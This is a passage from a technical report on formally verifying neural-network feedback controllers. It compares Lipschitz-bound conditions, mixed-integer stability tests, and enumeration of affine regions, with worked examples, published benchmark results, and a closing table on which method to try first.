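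One can keep the sign by putting the network's slope restriction and the plant into the same inequality. If two states differ by $\delta x$ and the unit's outputs differ by $\delta z$, then

$$(0.9\,\delta x - 0.5\,\delta z)^2 - \delta x^2 + 0.9\,\delta z(\delta x - \delta z) = -0.19\,\delta x^2 - 0.65\,\delta z^2.$$

The last term on the left is 0.9 times the slope restriction from LipSDP, so it is never negative. The squared distance between the two states therefore falls by at least 19% per step.

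For a deep network, an inequality of this kind has a row for every hidden unit and becomes slow to solve. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* combines it with a fast Lipschitz calculation, so the size of the final inequality depends on the widths of the last two layers and not on the depth. The gain condition is a special case of the result. The method applies to linear plants, with or without uncertain components attached. It could not prove the spike example stable, because it also works by proving that trajectories approach one another.

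### When a Lipschitz bound is exact

If a cell lies inside one affine region, where $u(x) = c^\top x + c_0$, the local Lipschitz constant in the ∞-norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $c$. Multiplying this constant by the cell's half-width $h$ gives exactly the difference between the maximum of $u$ over the cell and its value at the centre. For $u = 3x_1 - x_2$ and $h = 0.1$, the difference is 0.4, reached at the corner where $x_1$ is largest and $x_2$ is smallest. So for a single command on such a cell, a local Lipschitz bound and a linear program give the same answer.

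The norm product can be exact for a whole network, but only under restrictive conditions. In the ∞-norm it is enough that

- no weight is negative,
- all the rows of a layer's weight matrix have the same sum, and
- some input activates every unit at once.

Suppose every input rises by a small $\delta$ from that point. If each row of the first matrix sums to 2, each first-layer unit rises by $2\delta$. If each row of the next matrix sums to 3, each of its outputs rises by $6\delta$, which matches the norm product of 2 × 3 = 6. The argument fails when the row sums are unequal. For example, if a single output adds two units whose rows sum to 1 and 3, the true constant is 4, but the norm product is 3 × 2 = 6.

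Negative weights are the more common problem. Suppose two ReLU units compute the same weighted sum, $x$, and the output adds them with weights 50 and −49. The network outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. An exact method returns 1, but the product of the layer norms is 99, and LipSDP cannot go below 50 because its relaxation allows one unit's output to change while the other's stays fixed.

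A controller can satisfy the sign condition only if increasing each input always moves the command in a fixed direction. This is plausible for braking, where more speed or less distance requires more brake (one can use negative distance as the input), but much less plausible when the input is a camera image.

A loose Lipschitz bound may still be good enough. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, one step of the proof must show that a ball of radius $\mu$ lies inside the set where $V(x) \le r$. The network for $V$ is designed to keep its Lipschitz constant at most a chosen $\gamma_V$. If $\gamma_V\mu \le r$, no further calculation is needed. Otherwise, the program starts a branch-and-bound search.

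### Fabiani and Goulart's two conditions

Fabiani and Goulart (2021), in *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers*, use a Lipschitz constant in a way that avoids much of this looseness. As in the power-converter example, the network imitates model predictive control (MPC), which is already known to stabilise the plant. Write $e(x)$ for the difference between the network's command and the MPC command. The loop is then

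$$x(t+1) = Ax(t) + B\,u_{\mathrm{MPC}}(x(t)) + B\,e(x(t)),$$

which is the stable MPC loop with a disturbance. Only the disturbance has to be small, so the controller itself can be as steep as MPC requires.

One condition limits the largest error, $\bar e$. Its Lyapunov function $V$ is the cost that MPC minimises. Without the disturbance, each step reduces $V$ to at most $\gamma V$ for some $\gamma < 1$. The disturbance moves the next state by at most $s\bar e$, where $s$ depends on $B$, and so raises $V$ by at most $L_V s\bar e$. While $V$ is large, the reduction outweighs the rise. The state therefore moves into a set $V \le b$ around the equilibrium, where $b$ is proportional to $\bar e$. The argument works if

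$$\bar e < \frac{(\rho-\gamma)\,c}{s\,L_V},$$

where $V \le c$ is the largest such set within the permitted states and $\rho$, between $\gamma$ and 1, is the factor by which $V$ is certain to shrink per step outside the smaller set. A $\rho$ close to 1 permits a larger error but guarantees only slow convergence.

A bound on the size of the error can't prove convergence to the equilibrium itself, because an error of constant size would keep pushing the state away. The other condition therefore limits the error's Lipschitz constant, $L_e$. If $e(0) = 0$, the disturbance at $x$ is at most $L_e$ times as long as $x$, up to the factor for $B$, so it fades as the state approaches zero. Near the equilibrium no MPC constraint is active, and MPC acts as a linear controller. Let $\bar A$ be the matrix of that linear loop, with $\|\bar A^k\| \le \varsigma\lambda^k$ for some $\lambda < 1$. Then the state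 converges exponentially to zero if

$$L_e < \frac{-\lambda\ln\lambda}{s'\varsigma},$$

where $s'$ again depends on $B$. To combine the two results, $\bar e$ must be so small that the set $V \le b$ fits inside the region where MPC is linear.

Fabiani and Goulart compute both $\bar e$ and $L_e$ exactly, each with a mixed-integer linear program. $L_e$ is the slope of the steepest piece of the error, so it is not an overestimate. They also reduce the effect of isolated steep pieces by computing $L_e$ only on the small set $V \le b$.

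The conditions are still only sufficient. The Lipschitz limit can be conservative even in a worst-case sense, although Fabiani and Goulart argue that the limits are not, since some error slightly above the limit could conceivably prevent convergence. If MPC alone gives the loop $x(t+1) = 0.1x(t)$ with $B = 1$, any $L_e$ below 0.9 leaves the loop stable, but the formula never gives a limit above 0.37, because $-\lambda\ln\lambda$ is at most $1/e$. The limit is too low because the last step of their proof replaces an expression of the form $1+z$ with the larger $e^z$. Without that step, the limit is $(1-\lambda)/(s'\varsigma)$, which is 0.9 here.

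With more than one state variable, ignoring the direction of the disturbance can cost far more. Take

$$\bar A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 10 \\ 0 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The error enters only the first state variable, which converges for any $L_e$ below 0.5. The second state variable halves at every step whatever the controller does. But the powers of $\bar A$ grow before they shrink, which makes $\varsigma$ large, so even with the best choice of $\lambda$ the formula gives a limit on $L_e$ of only about 0.012. This is about 40 times too strict, even though the error is a single affine function with a known slope.

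### The double-integrator test

In *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Schwan and colleagues compared these conditions with a direct test on a double integrator, one of the simplest plants in control theory. Its state is the position and velocity of a mass, and the command sets the acceleration. They checked a range of networks against one MPC controller.

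| What the proof establishes | Largest permitted error | Largest permitted Lipschitz constant of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence to a neighbourhood of the equilibrium | 0.1673 | no limit |
| Exponential stability | 0.0010 | 0.0436 |

As mentioned earlier, the measured Lipschitz constants were generally orders of magnitude too high, so the conditions could not prove exponential stability. The direct mixed-integer test, which does not use the Lipschitz constant, proved asymptotic stability for many of the same networks. (Asymptotic stability means that the state converges to the equilibrium, without a guaranteed exponential rate.)

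If an error rises from −0.001 to 0.001 over a distance of 0.002, for example, its slope is 1, which is 23 times the limit. Ordinary training penalises wrong commands but not wrong slopes. The borders between regions cause another problem when $L_e$ covers the whole range. Suppose MPC changes slope at $x = 1$ and the network does so at 1.001. Between these two borders, the slope of the error is the full difference between the two MPC slopes. Moving the borders closer together reduces the error but not its slope.

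Schwan and colleagues do not say how they computed the Lipschitz constants, but they refer to Fabiani and Goulart, whose method is exact, so the constants are probably exact. If so, a tighter Lipschitz bound would have made no difference. For the networks that passed the direct test, the condition itself is too strict. It requires a gentle slope throughout a set, while stability requires only that the error be small compared with the distance from the equilibrium.

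### Evidence in favour of the Lipschitz conditions

The result comes from one plant, the double integrator, with two state variables and one reference controller, so it may not carry over to other systems. The direct test is also harder to compute because it requires solving a mixed-integer program with an indefinite quadratic objective, which curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. The Lipschitz conditions need only linear objectives. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) similarly reports that certificates with quadratic terms generally take longer to verify.

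Fabiani and Goulart's experiments were more favourable. They controlled rows of two to four masses joined by springs and dampers, with four to eight state variables and up to three commands. The networks had two or three hidden layers and 40 to about 70 hidden units. In the table, bracketed figures are the limits, and the Lipschitz constants apply to the small set $V \le b$.

| Case | Largest error | Lipschitz constant of the error | Time to compute both | Time to list the MPC controller's regions |
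|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.002 (1.52) | 0.17 (0.19) | 22 s | 122 s (2,235 regions) |
| b | 0.007 (1.78) | 0.02 (0.21) | 225 s | 810 s (9,161 regions) |
| c | 0.283 (1) | 1.49 (0.14) | 1,457 s | over 1 hour |
| d | 0.009 (0.72) | 0.04 (0.12) | 868 s | over 1 hour |
| e | 0.007 (0.71) | 0.001 (0.12) | 1,119 s | over 1 hour |
| f | 0.031 (0.47) | 0.8 (0.1) | 3,497 s | over 1 hour |

The error was below its limit in all six cases. The Lipschitz constant was below its limit in four cases and 8 to 11 times too high in the other two, c and f. But the networks in c and f performed almost exactly like MPC in simulations from 1,000 starting states. This suggests that the condition was too strict for them, although simulations can't prove it.

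The result depended heavily on using a small set. Fabiani and Goulart found the Lipschitz condition hard to satisfy on the whole region where MPC is linear, and the program could take much longer to solve there. The choice of set may therefore explain part of the contrast with the double integrator.

These results also bear on the earlier claim that the time needed to solve a mixed-integer program need not grow with the state dimension. Cases d and e have the same number of hidden units and commands, but d has six state variables and e has eight. The program for the largest error took 825 seconds for d and 1,083 for e, an increase of 31%. Adding a second command raised the time much more, from 13 seconds in case a to 225 in case b. These two comparisons agree with the claim, but they are weak evidence.

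Fabiani and Goulart estimated $c$ and $L_V$ numerically, so the limits on the error are not strictly proved. The limits were 3.5 to 760 times the measured errors, which leaves some room for inaccuracy in the estimates. Fabiani and Goulart also set $\rho$ to 0.9999. With a step of 0.1 seconds, this guarantees only that $V$ halves about every 12 minutes outside the small set, even if the masses settle faster in practice.

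The last column shows the time needed to list the regions of the MPC controller that the network replaces, so it does not show how long listing the network's own regions would take.

A Lipschitz constant is also useful close to the equilibrium, where direct tests of a Lyapunov function are difficult. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* excludes a small ball around the equilibrium from verification, so it does not establish asymptotic stability. Fabiani and Goulart's Lipschitz condition can complete the proof if it holds on a set that contains the ball. If the ball lies inside one affine region and the plant is linear, the eigenvalues of that region's matrix determine exactly whether the equilibrium is asymptotically stable.

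### Exactness and nonlinear plants

Region enumeration represents the network exactly, but it represents the closed loop exactly only if the plant is also piecewise affine. For any other plant, one has to replace the plant with a simpler model before using linear programs.

One option is to enclose the plant in a family of linear models. For a pendulum within 60° of its resting position, $\sin\theta$ equals $m\theta$ with $m$ between 0.827 and 1. A proof that covers every $m$ in this range also covers the pendulum. But the family includes motions that no pendulum can make, so a failed check may be a false alarm. For example, it allows $m = 1$ at 60° and $m = 0.827$ near zero. The enclosure is tighter over a smaller range, with $m$ between 0.989 and 1 within 15° of rest.

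In *Robust stabilization of polytopic systems via fast and reliable neural network-based approximations*, Fabiani and Goulart (2022) work with families of this kind, in which the linear model may change at every step. They again compare the network with a controller known to work and find the largest error exactly with a mixed-integer program. The guarantee is weaker than in their earlier paper because the proof shows only that the state enters a set around the equilibrium and stays there, not that it converges to the equilibrium.

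Another option is to cut the angle's range into slices and replace the sine in each slice with a straight line. A line joining two points on the sine curve whose angles differ by $h$ radians deviates from the curve by at most $h^2/8$ between them. An accuracy of 0.001 therefore requires slices of about 0.09 radians, or 24 slices from −60° to 60°. Each slice may cut the network's regions into further pieces. If the plant multiplies functions of two state variables, the slices usually have to cover both, and 24 slices per variable make 576 boxes. The number of boxes grows exponentially, as it does for a grid, but only with the number of variables that enter the plant nonlinearly.

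One can also replace the plant with a ReLU network, as in the taxiing example. Extending a proof from the learned plant to the real one requires a bound $\eta$ on the error in the learned model's next state. If the certificate $V$ has Lipschitz constant $L_V$, its value at the real next state can exceed its value at the predicted one by up to $L_V\eta$, which is 0.1 when $L_V = 10$ and $\eta = 0.01$. If $V$ falls by 10% per step in the learned loop, it is then guaranteed to fall in the real loop only while it is above 1. The proof again gives convergence to a neighbourhood whose size depends on a Lipschitz constant.

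Finding $\eta$ is itself a verification problem. The bound must hold for every state and command, so the problem has more dimensions than the closed loop, and solving it means comparing a ReLU network with a function that has no affine regions. Error measured on test data is not enough, just as a sampled slope is not a Lipschitz bound, because samples can miss the worst case. Proofs that start from a linearised plant also leave an approximation error unbounded. Schwan and colleagues linearised the power converter before verifying its controller, so their proof is exact only for the linear model.

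## Controllers with many pieces and proofs over many time steps

Checking every affine region gives the tightest answer for a piecewise affine loop, but it is practical only if there are few enough regions. Trained networks have far fewer regions than the theoretical maximum, though the number still grows steeply with the input dimension. It can also grow with the number of time steps a property covers, because each step can split the regions from the step before.

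### How many regions trained networks have

The standard estimate dates from 2019. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, studied ReLU networks with random weights, which is how networks start out before training. They found that such a network has on average about

$$\frac{(Hw)^d}{d!}$$

regions, where $Hw$ is the total number of hidden units. They proved an upper limit of this form, up to a constant, for the number of regions per unit of volume. The formula for the whole input space rests on a heuristic argument and on experiments. Its exponent is $d$, whereas the theoretical maximum is of order $w^{Hd}$. For three layers of 32 units and two inputs, the estimate is 96²/2 = 4,608, while bounding each layer separately allows up to 148 million.

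A network can approach the maximum only if its units switch on and off many times along a single line. A unit in a later layer does this when its weighted sum crosses zero repeatedly, which requires either very large weights or carefully coordinated ones, as in the function described earlier whose number of pieces doubles with every layer. With ordinary weights, each unit switches about once along a line.

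Training did not change the number of regions much. Hanin and Rolnick trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and counted the regions on two-dimensional planes through the 784-dimensional input space. The counts stayed close to their starting values for 20 passes through the data. In networks trained to memorise random labels, a task on which more regions should help, the count also changed only by a small factor.

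More recent counts vary more. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, listed every region where all inputs lie between −1 and 1, for classifiers trained on random points with random labels. The table also includes two networks from Vincent and Schwager. The ranges in the last column come from training sets of different sizes.

| Network (layers × units) | Inputs | Estimate for the whole space | Regions before training | Regions after training |
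|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10, random weights | 2 | 200 | 166 | not trained |
| 2 × 20, model of an oscillator | 2 | 800 | not reported | 248 |
| 3 × 32, classifier | 2 | 4,608 | 1,151 | 41 to 4,229 |
| 3 × 16, classifier | 3 | 18,432 | 868 | 608 to 1,281 |
| 3 × 32, classifier | 3 | 147,456 | 12,657 | 6,163 to 12,209 |

The estimate is too high in every row, partly because the classifier counts cover only a box. With two inputs, the number of regions rose almost fourfold when the network had 500 points to memorise. With 10,000 points, it fell by a factor of 28, and the network failed to learn a useful boundary between the labels. The count also depends on the training algorithm. With 5,000 points, replacing one common optimiser with another raised it from 452 to 962.

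A controller that works has presumably not collapsed in this way, so its region count is probably within a few times the starting value, though this is inferred from classifiers. The counts before training also have a standard deviation of at most 4 regions across five random seeds. That is surprisingly small for three-layer networks with independent weights, so the true variation between networks may be larger.

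Networks also tend to need more units to learn a function than to represent it. Qi and colleagues fitted three-layer networks to single-input functions with four affine pieces. The smallest network that was accurate enough in all three runs had 108 hidden units, although four units in one layer could represent such a function exactly. A trained controller may therefore have many more regions than its task requires, in which case training methods could be designed to reduce the number.

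### Regions along a trajectory

The best-known measurements on controllers are instead counts of region changes along a trajectory. In *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues trained controllers for four simulated walking, running and swimming robots, using 18 architectures with 32 to 192 hidden units in one to four layers, and five random seeds for each architecture. They then drew a straight line between each pair of successive states in an episode and counted how often the controller's region changed along it.

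For a running robot with 17 inputs, the number of region changes along the final controller's path rose by about 50% during training. This number was roughly proportional to the number of hidden units and slightly higher in deeper networks. Networks trained to imitate the finished controllers showed no such rise and crossed fewer regions, though different starting weights may explain part of this.

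These numbers are much smaller than the number of regions in the whole input space. In a network with one hidden layer, a straight line crosses each unit's switching surface at most once, so with 192 units it passes through at most 193 regions. With 17 inputs, the same network can have about $10^{24}$ regions. A proof has to cover every state in a full-dimensional range, not just those along a one-dimensional trajectory, so a controller can have too many regions to enumerate even if its simulated trajectories cross few of them.

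The same reasoning may explain why doubling the width only about doubled the number of regions in the border tests of Jouret and colleagues. With two state variables, the border of the safe set is a line, so the number of regions touching it should grow in proportion to the number of units rather than to its square. This assumes that their counts include only regions on the border. With eight state variables, the border has seven dimensions, so the advantage is much smaller.

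### What extra pieces do to each method

Suppose a controller approximates $u = x^2$ for $x$ between 0 and 1 with $n$ straight pieces of equal width, and the task is to prove that $u$ never exceeds 1.1. Increasing $n$ affects each method differently.

- Enumeration has to check $n$ pieces.
- The true Lipschitz constant is $2 - 1/n$, the slope of the last piece. It stays below 2 for any $n$, and two cells are enough for the proof.
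- The norm product can also stay the same. One ReLU provides the initial slope of $1/n$, and $n-1$ others each raise the slope by $2/n$. With first-layer weights of 1, the norm product in the ∞-norm is the sum of these numbers, which is again $2 - 1/n$.
- Bound propagation replaces each unit that may switch by its chord. Adding up the chords gives $u \le x$ for every $n$, which proves the property without any split.

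In a single-input network built like this one, the norm product equals the initial slope plus the sum of all the changes in slope, each taken as a positive number. Dividing a smooth curve into finer pieces leaves this sum almost unchanged, but in the earlier zigzag example every turn adds 2. Trained networks can do worse than either, because units that largely cancel each other add to the norm product without adding much to the function. How fast the norm product grows with the number of regions in trained controllers is an empirical question.

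More units lengthen each calculation, even when the number of cells or splits stays the same. For enumeration, both the number of regions and the time per region can grow. *AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that works layer by layer and also handles convolution, pooling and residual connections. If $m$ units of the next layer switch inside a region, splitting that region can take on the order of $m(m+1)^d$ linear programs. With $m = 32$, this is about 35,000 for two inputs and 41 billion for six. These are worst-case counts, and few units switch in small regions.

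### Ten steps of a learned oscillator

To check a property over several steps, one can join copies of the loop end to end, so that the starting state is the only input. Vincent and Schwager did this with a network that has two hidden layers of 20 units and predicts the state of a van der Pol oscillator 0.1 seconds ahead. The oscillator has two state variables and a stable equilibrium. The network models a plant without a controller, but a closed loop repeats its steps in the same way.

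One step has 248 regions and ten steps have 33,946, or 137 times as many. If every step cut every region into 248 pieces, ten steps would have about $10^{24}$. The 2019 estimate is much closer. It gives 100 times as many regions for two inputs, because ten copies have ten times as many hidden units and the estimate grows with the square of that number. This suggests that the count grows on the order of $T^d$ over $T$ steps, not exponentially. But two counts are too few to establish a rate, and the estimate is for independent random weights, whereas here the same weights repeat.

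In the toy loop at the start of the report, every state keeps its sign, so there are two pieces after any number of steps. But a loop that repeatedly stretches its range and folds it back can double the number of pieces at every step.

The oscillator model is a homeomorphism, so Vincent and Schwager could use the shortcut described earlier. Their program explored 2,735 of the 33,946 regions and took 1 minute instead of 16.

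For the much larger camera-guided taxiing loop, the analysis worked back one step at a time instead of joining the steps. If joining them had made the number of regions grow as $T^2$, 51 steps would have had about 243 million regions, which would have taken 13 years to list at the speed of the original enumeration. These figures are extrapolated, but they show why working one step at a time can be necessary.

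### Lipschitz bounds over many steps

Let $K$ now be a Lipschitz bound for one step of the whole loop. After $T$ steps, two states can be up to $K^T$ times as far apart as they were at the start. For a fixed margin, each side of a cell has to shrink by that factor, so the number of cells grows by a factor of

$$K^{Td}.$$

With two state variables and $K = 1.28$, ten steps multiply the number of cells by about 139, close to the growth in the oscillator's regions. (The oscillator's factor of 137 covers only the nine steps after the first, for which the matching $K$ is 1.31.)

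The oscillator's own $K$ is probably a little higher. One of its equations is

$$\dot x_2 = x_1 + x_2(x_1^2 - 1).$$

Near $x_1 = 2$, roughly the outer edge of the region of attraction, a small difference in $x_2$ grows at a rate of 3 per second, or by a factor of about $e^{0.3} = 1.35$ per step. Over nine more steps, this growth would multiply the number of cells in a uniform grid by about 220. The grid would grow somewhat faster than the list of regions did, even with an exact one-step constant. This comparison is an inference, because Vincent and Schwager did not run a grid.

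If $K$ is below 1, extra steps make the proof easier, because each step of the loop brings states closer together. If $K$ is above 1, the bound $K^T$ may be far larger than the true growth over $T$ steps. For example, the matrix used earlier to test the conditions of Fabiani and Goulart stretches some vectors tenfold in a single step, yet all its trajectories converge to zero.

A mixed-integer search over ten joined steps uses ten copies of the network, so a network with 40 hidden units needs up to 400 yes/no variables instead of 40. Units that cannot switch need no variable, but the limits on later units usually get looser with each step, which makes it harder to show that those units cannot switch.

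### What a one-step certificate costs

A certificate, such as a Lyapunov function or a supermartingale, avoids this growth because its conditions involve only one step of the loop.

A certificate can also prove that a controller meets a deadline. In the emergency braking benchmark, the car starts at up to 30 metres per second and has to stop within 238 steps. If $V$ is the car's speed and falls by at least 0.127 metres per second at every step while the car is moving, the car stops within 237 steps. Verifying this requires checking an inequality over one step, rather than analysing a network that repeats the step 238 times.

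Finding the certificate is the difficult part. For the taxiing loop, the linear program for a Lyapunov function mentioned earlier would need roughly four variables per region, and Vincent and Schwager expected preparing it to take longer than solving it. A neural certificate avoids this program but needs repeated rounds of training and checking. Its own pieces also divide the regions further, at both the current state and the next one.

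For a property that covers only a few steps, joining the steps may be quicker than searching for a certificate. Computing preimages repeatedly is a third option for piecewise affine loops, but the number of polyhedra can grow with each step.

### Thousands of sensor inputs

When a property has to hold for every combination of thousands of sensor readings, a grid has too many cells to check, as the colour braking benchmark showed. Full enumeration is also impractical, because with at least 1,000 inputs, a single hidden layer of 1,000 units can have about $10^{301}$ regions.

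What remains practical is to bound the command near a single image, using a Lipschitz bound or a search that splits units.

A surrogate for the camera reduces the analysis of the whole loop's motion to a few variables. Hanin and Rolnick's plane counts suggest why this also helps with enumeration. A plane through the 784-dimensional input space met only about $(Hw)^2/2$ regions, so the exponent was the dimension of the plane rather than the number of pixels. The formula may not carry over exactly, because a surrogate's images form a curved surface and its own hidden units add pieces. The taxiing loop is at least consistent with the formula, since its regions could still be listed even though the controller takes 128 pixels as input.

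### Which method to try first

The table gives a starting point for each kind of problem. "Tested" means this kind of proof has been carried out in a published experiment, which may not have compared all the methods on the same controller. The other entries are inferences from how the methods scale.

| Input dimension | Number of pieces | Plant | Property | Method to try first | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
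| 2 or 3 | Up to about 100,000 | Piecewise affine | Region of attraction | Full enumeration, then repeated preimages | Tested with 2 states; listing 93,298 regions took 44 hours |
| 2 or 3 | Millions | Piecewise affine | Stability | One-step certificate, checked by bound propagation with input splitting | Inference for this many regions |
| 2 or 3 | Any number, or smooth units | Nonlinear and noisy | Reach a target and avoid an unsafe set, with no time limit | Cells, a tight Lipschitz bound and a one-step certificate | Tested; with 4 states, half the runs failed |
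| 2 to 8 | Up to about 8,000 on the border | Linear, continuous time | Never leave a given polyhedron | Enumeration of border regions | Tested, with only 16 hidden units at 8 states |
| 2 to 8 | Not counted; about 100 hidden units or fewer | Linear | Stability of a network that imitates a known controller | Mixed-integer search | Tested |
| 4 to 12 | Too many to list | Nonlinear | Reach or avoid a set within a few seconds | Bound propagation or another set-based tool, splitting the starting set | Tested; at most 6 of the 12 states varied at the start |
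| 6 or more | Too many to list | Already stable, with a small Lipschitz constant | Stability with a wide margin | One Lipschitz bound for the whole range, with training that penalises it | Inference |
| Thousands of sensor readings | Too many to list | None; the network alone | Small changes to one image barely alter the command | One Lipschitz bound, then bound propagation with unit splitting | Inference |
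| Thousands of sensor readings, few states | Too many to list over all images | Any | Safety or stability of the whole loop | A surrogate for the camera, then the row that matches the number of states | Tested with 2 states; the proof covers only the surrogate |
| Thousands of independent readings, no surrogate | Too many to list | Any | Safety of the whole loop | No exact method looks practical; a gain condition may work if the plant is already stable | Inference |
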